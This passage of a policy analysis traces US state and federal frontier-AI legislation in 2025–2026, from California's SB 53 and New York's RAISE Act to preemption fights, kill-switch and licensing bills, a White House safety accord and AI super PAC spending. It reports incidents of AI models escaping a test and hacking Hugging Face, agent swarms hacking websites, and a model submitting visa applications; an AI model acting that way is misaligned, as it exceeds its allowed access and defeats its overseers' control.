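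The experts published their report in June 2025, and in July Wiener added transparency rules to SB 53, a more modest bill. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presents the expanded bill as turning the group's recommendations into law. Large companies would publish their safety plans and report the most critical incidents, and their employees could raise concerns without fear of retaliation. Wiener had a good reason to describe the bill this way, since a governor would find it awkward to veto the advice of his own experts. He had also dropped some of what companies had hated most. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that SB 53 and similar bills in New York and Michigan focus on transparency and leave out SB 1047's liability for developers. It attributes the focus on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

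| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take safeguards against catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and keep it up to date |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Emergency shutdown | Developers must be able to do it | Not required |
| Companies renting out computing power | Some duties | None |
| Oversight | New Board of Frontier Models | Attorney general enforces; no new board |
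| Sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Economic Security California Action | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action |
| Prominent opponents | Venture capitalists, business groups, some academics, Lofgren | Technology business groups |

Legislators gave up more in the last weeks. The final changes, listed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The law's heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them. The EU can fine a company 3%. Contractors lost whistleblower protection. Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally, though they must send the state confidential summaries. Legislators also narrowed some kinds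 of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, so a developer whose model breaks out of a test without hurting anyone may not have to report it.

In return, the bill won Anthropic's support, so opponents could no longer claim that every frontier developer found such rules unworkable. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented it as good for innovation as well as safety.

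SB 1047 probably made SB 53 possible. Newsom set up the expert group in response to SB 1047, and wrote in his veto message that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about the dangers of AI. Wiener also learned from the defeat, in detail, what the governor and industry disliked. If advocates had asked only for transparency in 2024, they might have got it a year earlier, or they might have had to settle for less.

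### New York and Illinois build on it

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, before California had finished its own. Governor Kathy Hochul took six months to decide on it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she reportedly threatened to replace the entire text with California's law or veto the bill, but its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes to the bill followed pressure from the technology industry.

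Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, on condition that legislators amend it in the new year. In a memorandum, she complained that the original text imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state Senate passed the amendments 58 to 1, according to AI Law Wiki (2026), and Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought most of the law into line with California's and lowered the penalties. They also define large developers by revenue, with a threshold of $500 million, rather than by how much they spend on computing, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

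Bores did get a rule-writing office, which California lacks. From January 2027, this new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules for frontier developers and enforce them, so the state can tighten the details without another legislative vote. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also lists extra provisions on how companies respond to incidents and disclose their owners.

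Illinois went further against much less opposition. Its House passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it is the first state law to make large developers pay an independent auditor to check their compliance each year, though this requirement starts only in January 2028. Illinois legislators added the requirement to a text that two governors and at least one frontier developer had already accepted, which was presumably easier than proposing an entirely new bill.

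Lima-Strong's *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (2025) suggested that other states might use California's law as a template. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have now created a de facto national standard, since developers will want to operate in all of them. Illinois legislators estimate that these states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026).

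Levi and colleagues, at another law firm, call the same laws part of an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are defensible, because a company faces different regulators and deadlines, but a developer that has written a safety framework for California has done much of the work for New York and Illinois. The argument that companies can't cope with fifty sets of rules is therefore stronger for AI in general than for frontier safety, where there are three similar laws.

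### Why these states could act

Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in all three states, and none of them has anything like the 60-vote requirement in the US Senate. State legislatures also pass far more of what they consider. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that wants federal preemption, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That is 11.6%, about eight times the share of measures that got through the Congress of 2023–2024. (Many of the 1,134 had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and some of them were probably easy to support.)

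Democratic control alone can't explain which states legislated, because about a dozen other states with Democratic governors and legislatures had no frontier law when Illinois passed its own. It may still be close to necessary. In Michigan, where the parties split control of the legislature, the bill that the Carnegie Endowment compared with SB 53 has not become law.

Individual legislators also mattered. Wiener wrote both Californian bills, introducing the second within months of the veto. Bores, a former software engineer, was able to negotiate technical definitions with the governor's staff. A member of Congress could do the same, but would have to satisfy far more people. Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California. Their presence gave the state's legislators experts to consult, but also made the industry's objections harder for a governor to ignore.

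In each state, the hardest step was getting the governor's signature. Persuading one person is easier than clearing six veto points in Washington, and a governor who objects can explain what would change their mind. But companies can also concentrate their efforts on that one person. Newsom and Hochul both signed much weaker texts than their legislatures had first passed, so advocates got much less than their large legislative majorities suggested.

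### A moratorium, a defence bill and an executive order

While states were writing these laws, Republicans in Washington tried to stop them by putting a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's 2025 budget bill. That improved the moratorium's chances, because the bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate and the president's party badly wanted it to pass. State legislators, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans objected, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

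In November Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). His allies tried to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025) argued that it was irresponsible to stop the states from acting while there were no meaningful federal protections. Republican governors were among those urging Congress to protect state laws, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2025). Congress passed the defence bill without the moratorium.

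A president can't repeal a state law, so Trump tried to discourage state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and barring states with "onerous" ones from part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

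The order didn't deter Hochul, who signed the RAISE Act eight days later, or Illinois legislators, only five of whom voted against their state's bill. The best evidence that the order had an effect comes from Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act broadly regulated high-risk uses of AI, and both Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued to stop it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law that mainly requires companies to notify people. EPIC says the new version removes many important safety and testing requirements. But legislators had amended the Act before, and local companies had complained about it from the start, so the lawsuits may only have sped up the change.

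### Offering a federal law in exchange

The moratorium would have given the states' defenders nothing in return, but in March 2026 Republicans began to offer something. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee senator whose amendment had removed the moratorium, released a draft called the Trump America AI Act, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A summary from her office says the draft would have required large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks and report to the Department of Homeland Security, while overriding state laws on the same subject. So at least one leader of the 2025 revolt had objected to preemption without a federal replacement, not to preemption itself.

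On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explained that the draft would "federalize" the Californian, New York and Illinois frontier laws by turning their main requirements into national ones, which state attorneys general could still enforce. It would have preempted other laws without replacing them, such as a Californian law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) observes that the draft's text does not distinguish between these two groups of laws.

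Safety groups now had to decide whether a national law was worth the loss of state ones. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the preemption a "generational mistake", and the group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on loss of control but opposed the draft because of the preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the preemption. Industry groups, civil society and labour all opposed parts of it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The White House also had doubts because it was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft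 bill to regulate AI* (2026).

Some people worried that this argument would keep Congress from passing a federal AI law at all. A commentary in Fortune (2026) warned that lawmakers might let one divisive issue hold up everything else.

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks on revisions and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, having narrowed the preemption to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Like the June draft, the bill did not preempt general laws or rules on how people use AI, and it expressly protected laws about minors. The narrowing was a real concession to most opponents of preemption, but not to the groups that had fought for frontier laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the kind of statute the clause was meant to cover. The bill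 also gave officials 180 days to write some of the replacement rules. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date, asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their replacements were ready, according to Capitol Releases.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). After Democrats won the midterm elections, Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act on 19 November. It included "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state rules and leave stronger ones in place.

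By early December Congress had three main frontier bills: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and the Republican Celeste Maloy. None of them overrides stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable", but it may have reduced Republican support. Obernolte, who co-wrote the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the new version, and Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three. Industry and many Republicans hoped a federal law would preempt state laws, so a bill that doesn't may be harder to pass. The CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, though this rests on its own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

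### A strong coalition or an easy defence?

The coalition against preemption is unusually broad. Governors and state legislators wanted to keep their power to make laws, and attorneys general wanted laws to enforce. Child safety groups feared losing rules on chatbots, and some conservatives distrust both large technology companies and Washington. More than 50 Republican state legislators wrote to the White House to object to the executive order, according to *GUARDRAILS Act 2026 Explained*, an unsigned article. AI safety groups were only one part of the coalition, and probably not the part that worried Republican senators most.

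Its record looks impressive, but for once it was defending the status quo, which is easier than changing it. Suppose each of the three attempts in Congress (the budget bill, the defence bill and the Obernolte-Trahan proposal) had a 30% chance of success against ordinary opposition. That number is invented, and generous by the standards of Congress. All three would still fail about a third of the time, since 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.34.

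The vote on the moratorium is better evidence of strength than the other two. Republicans controlled both chambers and had found a way around the 60-vote requirement, so the moratorium faced fewer obstacles than usual. But they held only 53 Senate seats, so four Republicans could remove the moratorium by voting with all the Democrats. The 99 to 1 margin is weak evidence of how many senators really opposed it, because few want to be on record defending a provision that is going to lose.

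The changes to the Obernolte-Trahan proposal also suggest that its critics had some strength, since Obernolte and Trahan kept giving ground to people they could have ignored. The proposal was narrowed in July, after weeks of criticism and before the election, so the new Democratic majority can't explain that change. The move to a floor in November is more ambiguous, because Trahan may have been answering the critics or may just have needed Republican votes less.

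So far the coalition's members have only had to agree on what to block. The July bill showed how a sponsor could divide them by overriding only state laws on frontier AI while protecting those on children and consumers. Passing any of the December bills, by contrast, would require 60 senators to support new duties for AI developers, and a Republican governor who wants Washington to leave the states alone has no obvious reason to help with that.

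## What moved Washington in 2026, and how far?

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Whittlestone had advised advocates to have proposals ready for such a moment, and several members of Congress had them ready. By early December members had proposed ways to shut down, license or slow the most advanced models, and President Trump had got six companies to sign a safety accord, but Congress had passed no law on frontier AI.

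### When a disaster leads to a law

The political scientist Thomas Birkland set out the best-known theory of focusing events in *After Disaster* (1997). The oil spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska fits his definition very well, but the break-in at Hugging Face fits only part of it.

| Birkland's condition | Exxon Valdez, March 1989 | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden and fairly rare | Yes | Yes |
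| Harmful, or a sign of worse to come | About 11 million gallons of oil in the sea | A security breach, and a sign of worse |
| Harm falls on a particular place or group | Alaskan fishing towns | One technology company |
| Public and officials find out together | Yes, almost at once | OpenAI announced it in a blog post |

The last condition matters because it gives nobody time to prepare a convenient version of events. An oil company can't keep a large spill quiet while it decides how to explain it, but an AI company can do so with a break-in by its own model, at least until the victim notices.

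An event that meets all four conditions will probably get onto the agenda, but whether a law follows depends on who is already working on the problem. Birkland compared how Congress reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After earthquakes, a community of scientists and engineers was ready with proposals. No comparable community worked on hurricanes, and Congress mostly talked about relief. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, both sides were organised. Opponents of nuclear power saw a near-catastrophe, its defenders saw safety systems that had worked, and there was too little visible damage to settle the argument. The Hugging Face break-in looks more like Three Mile Island than like the oil spill.

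Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, partly over whether a federal law should override stricter state ones. Even after the spill, 17 months passed before President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act, which left the state laws in place. At that pace, a law prompted by the break-in would arrive around December 2027. Congress also had more time to pass a bill after the spill, because the tanker ran aground in the third month of its two-year term, whereas OpenAI's models broke out in the nineteenth.

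Similar events can have different results. After a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, a proposal for wider background checks on gun buyers got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. After the Uvalde school shooting in 2022, Congress passed a narrower gun law within about a month. People remember the disasters that led to laws, which makes focusing events look more powerful than they are.

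### A bill and a break-in in the same week

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, within days of OpenAI's disclosure. The bill was nearly finished beforehand, although its timing makes it look like a response to the break-in. The two had published their first draft on 4 June, soon after Illinois legislators passed their frontier bill and the White House issued an order on AI security, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A copy of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is time-stamped 10:56 a.m. on 22 July, so the sponsors had a few days at most after the disclosure to change a text they had been revising for seven weeks.

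The bill had three sponsors from each party, and *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Lori Trahan's office, quotes all six. Trahan and Obernolte spoke of AI's growing capabilities and the benefits of a single national standard. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, was pleased that the bill would spare start-ups. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" without mentioning a particular incident. Only Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the break-in, calling it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

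Scott Peters, a California Democrat, was the only one of the six who credited people outside Congress. He had backed the June draft to improve it, and he thanked researchers, experts and "civil society advocates" for helping. His account is credible because the sponsors narrowed the bill's preemption after weeks of criticism. But this is evidence that advocates changed the text, not that they persuaded anyone to sponsor the bill.

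Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was less satisfied than Peters. It complained that the July bill still let developers decide whether to release a model that posed a serious threat. The bill relied on private auditors to check companies' safety work, and ARI expected the auditing market to take years to develop.

The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the break-in. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists loss of control as a "critical safety incident", separately from incidents that cause catastrophic harm. Developers would have had to report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. California's law defines some incidents more narrowly, so it might not have covered the break-in.

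On the same day as the FRONTIER Act, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, unveiled a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The Washington Examiner's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents the bill as a consequence of the hack in its headline and says that it followed the "unprecedented" incident. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Lieu gave a more general reason, that AI systems might cause "catastrophic harm". He had signed a statement on extinction risk well before the hack, so he did not need it to convince him. The hack may have helped him find a Republican partner, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, or it may only have brought reporters to the announcement.

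One bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, did come directly from a campaign, though an unusual one. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. Whitesides's office says the bill "responds directly" to the statement, which is as explicit as the European Parliament's answer to the pause letter in 2023. As in that case, the response was smaller than the request. The bill would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the renamed American institute) only to track how far AI systems are developing their own successors.

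### Warnings from inside the companies

In the second week of September, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Other current and former employees of both companies also went public with fears about existential risk. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon backed him, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

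These warnings came from people who knew the technology and had money or careers to lose, so they were hard to dismiss as lobbying. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that the warnings revived existing proposals and that several new bipartisan efforts appeared within a week. Lieu promoted his shutdown bill again and privately suggested that Democratic leaders create a select committee on AI if they won the House. Subramanyam and a Republican, Russell Fry, started a caucus for small AI businesses, and the caucus planned to begin work on a federal framework.

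Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal cited the summer's incidents when they asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme for evaluating advanced AI. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had hacked public websites and systems, and that this had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. The senators themselves were already convinced, since they had introduced the bill in September 2025 and had proposed licensing for advanced AI two years before that. The incidents gave them an argument to use on colleagues, much as Kingdon would have predicted.

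Advocates gave a very similar explanation. ARI (2026) and its allies wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September that the incidents and the whistleblowers together made a strong response necessary. Neither the two senators nor the advocates attributed the new interest to lobbying. Lobbying may still have had an effect, since anyone asking for a vote would rather point to an emergency than to a campaign. But their explanations suggest that both groups thought incidents were the more persuasive argument.

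The most promising talks were between Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and two Republicans, Ted Cruz and John Thune. Cruz chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Thune, as majority leader, controlled the Senate's timetable. Hawley and Blumenthal had to ask for a vote, while Thune could schedule one. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises the terms that Reuters learned from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks:

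- developers would have a duty of care, meaning that they must design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks
- the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge this in federal court
- federal law would override state AI laws

The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz described the subject as catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, which is narrower than what the whistleblowers feared. He had also cancelled a markup due before the August recess, preferring to work on child safety. The break-in therefore does not seem to have made frontier AI the committee's top priority.

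The resignation probably didn't start these talks. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The terms leaked a day later and included court review, which negotiators seldom reach in a few days. The warnings may have added urgency, but not for long enough to produce a bill. Hashim and colleagues' December list of serious frontier proposals included none from Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune.

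### Eleven bills out of committee

By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Saxena reported that 11 had cleared committee over the summer and none had reached the House floor. We would expect this steep drop from the legislative logic, but in this case the reasons are also on record.

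House Speaker Mike Johnson had let it be known that the chamber would not act on AI before it left for a six-week recess, which lasted until after the November elections. Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Because the majority's leaders control floor time, that was enough to stop every AI bill without anyone having to vote against one. (A discharge petition could have got round Johnson, but only if Republicans had defied their own leaders.)

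In mid-September, senators from both parties told the Associated Press that they expected no AI legislation to advance. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed other unfinished business, including a budget, and asked, "So you think we’re going to get AI done?" Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment" (both quoted in Stanciuc). Warner's remark is close to Birkland's theory, and it implies that the summer's incidents had not been bad enough to make Congress act.

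The president was a further obstacle. On 14 September Trump wrote on social media that talk of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX". After the earlier crises that Solender cites, the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, Congress passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns, but President Biden wanted all three. A bill that the president calls unnecessary may need enough votes to override a veto.

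Lack of time can't be the whole explanation. The Associated Press reported that on 16 September the House passed a bill that would make state regulators consider whether data centres should pay the full cost of the new power they need. The bill imposes very little on anyone, and every member has constituents who pay for electricity. The Senate also found time in January to pass a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who made them, but according to Steptoe (2026), it was still waiting for the House to act in June.

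Leicht argued that safety bills would stay a low priority even if companies stopped objecting. September was a better test of this than 2023, because the heads of two leading developers were publicly asking for a slowdown. Congress still did not act, which supports the argument but isn't conclusive, since the president and the Speaker both objected for reasons of their own. Asking for regulation in general is also easier than accepting a particular bill, and Anthropic was soon circulating a draft that many advocates thought too weak.

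In October, Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the policy window felt "wide open". The House was away at the time, so Congress could not pass a law. This illustrates the difference between the agenda window and the decision window.

Congress had still enacted no frontier AI statute by early December, and its 2025–2026 term ends on 3 January. The 11 committee approvals expire then, along with every other unfinished bill. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, a month before the end of the term. A licensing law had no realistic chance of passing in that time, so the act and the other bills of that fortnight are better read as opening proposals for the new Congress.

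### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House could act while Congress was away. On 29 September, 15 days after the "hoax" message, Trump met technology executives and signed an executive order. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the order requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in official documents. The companies signed a separate safety accord the same day, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The accord has no legal force, and the order that does have it deals with vocabulary rather than safety.

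Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023, did not. Trump may not have changed his mind about the danger. The accord placed little burden on the companies, many of them were asking for something like it, and it let him show voters, five weeks before an election, that he had acted.

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to deal with the AI companies (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, who also heads the Federal Trade Commission, is one of the vice-chairs. Its first action was prompted by an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications (Gold's *Trump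 AI directive sparks questions* (2026)). Of all the official steps in 2026, this one has the clearest link to a single incident, and it may matter that the model had directly affected a government department.

In mid-October the force adopted its charter and told AI companies to report incidents. It warned, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If the 120 days began then, they end in mid-February. But a task force can't create a legal duty without a statute or a regulation based on one.

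The accord originally had four commitments and no dates. On 3 December the force and the companies agreed on some dates, listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

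All of this remains voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". There is no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 30 December, before anyone had examined a model. If the companies keep their word, outside auditors will still start about a year before the Illinois audit requirement takes effect, though it is less certain what they will do.

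The companies may still feel unable to refuse. Hashim and colleagues say that a law requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise what the Trump administration already does. The administration buys AI, controls chip exports and can investigate companies, so it has ways to press them to accept a voluntary request. The Federal Trade Commission can also sue companies for deceiving consumers, and Ferguson might argue that a broken public promise counts as deception. The first deadline has not yet passed, so nobody has tested this. Trump or his successor could also drop the accord as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order.

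### Relief or preparation?

Advocates have reason to worry that the accord will take the place of a law. A senator who would prefer not to vote on AI can now say the White House is dealing with it, and the companies can say they already hire auditors. In 2023, voluntary commitments and an executive order also came first, and no statute followed.

But the accord can't have stopped a bill in 2026, because no bill was close to passing. Two weeks before the companies signed, the Associated Press had found that nobody expected a vote. The accord also didn't satisfy Democrats. On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework of six principles for legislation and executive action (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)). The bills that members published in the following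 two months were stricter than anything on offer in July.

Three Republicans sponsored the FRONTIER Act in July, but by December only one formally backed any of the three main bills. The accord may have given the others a reason to wait. However, Trahan had changed the bill's preemption in a way that many Republicans disliked, and the Democrats had less need to compromise because they had just won the election. A statement from one of July's Republican sponsors that the accord had made legislation unnecessary would be much better evidence of the accord's effect than the drop in numbers.

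The accord could also make a law easier to pass. In the states, each legislature copied duties that companies had already accepted, and added to them. Once six developers are paying auditors, a federal requirement to do so would cost them little extra, and they might welcome a law that makes competitors pay too. The public deadlines also help. If a company has no auditor on 1 January, members of Congress can cite its promise at a hearing and ask why. So the accord probably did advocates little harm in 2026. Its effect in 2027 depends on whether the companies keep to it, and a statute may be more likely to pass if they don't.

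### Three bills for the next Congress

The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act have the same basic design, according to Hashim and colleagues. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much a company must do before the government steps in.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
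|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Not required, but the government can block a model | Required for every advanced model | Not a licence, but the commerce secretary can block release |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Safety standards | No binding federal ones | Conditions for a licence | Set by the government, and binding |
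| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | The regulator can impose them |

MONITOR would bar companies from releasing an advanced model without permission, which makes it sound the strictest, but a release licence does nothing about what happens before release. The models that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to addressing this problem because it would have government evaluators test models before a company uses them internally, as well as before the public gets them. However, a model could also escape from an evaluator's test.

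The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues describe as having an ambitious liability regime. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could apparently have used such a rule against OpenAI. Unlike inspection, liability gives a company a reason to prevent accidents that no regulator has thought of. It works less well for catastrophes, because no company could pay for the damage.

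The bill's most novel part would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has no power over companies today, limit the pace of AI development. The center could require a company to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing a model, and to maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The clause is much closer than the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act to what the 1,300 employees asked for in July. No published document shows that their statement led to the clause, but they had made the idea much easier for a member of Congress to propose.

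Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three and think its biggest problem is time. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress had passed the same text in June 2025, those measures would not have taken effect until December 2026, after the break-in, the resignation and the visa applications. The original FRONTIER Act was nominally faster, giving officials 180 days to write its main rules, but its audits also required a supply of licensed auditors. Some delay is hard to avoid, because the government has to hire evaluators before it can put them inside companies. If the new Congress took as long to pass the SAFE AI Act as an earlier one took to pass oil spill legislation, the bill would pass in December 2027 and most of it would start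 in June 2029, under a different president.

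## How much do industry money and elections matter?

AI companies, their investors and their critics funded more than $70 million of campaign spending in 2026, hoping to influence who is elected to the Congress that will decide on these bills. Super PACs that favoured AI safety rules or wanted to curb the industry spent $44.4 million, more than the $27.9 million spent by those that wanted light regulation (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*).

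| | Leading the Future | Public First | Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Anthropic ($40 million to its non-profit arm); Anthropic's chief executive and researchers | AI industry employees, teachers' unions, Democratic donors |
| Aim | Light rules and one federal law that overrides the states | Binding rules for frontier developers | Make AI industry money a liability for candidates |
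| November 2026 | Lost its competitive bets, won mostly safe seats | Its Democrats won, most of its Republicans lost | Every candidate they targeted lost |

These totals cover only part of the money. By late September AI companies and a few rich backers had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Some of that was still unspent after the election, and some went to non-profits that don't have to report most of what they do. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Intercept. A watchdog group has complained that this breaks disclosure rules.

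### Who won, and why it says little about money

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that punishes the industry's critics and rewards its friends in both parties. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92% in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

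AI money followed the same pattern. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The largest such expenditure was Leading the Future's $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). By Gage's count, the network opposed Democrats in two other competitive races and lost both.

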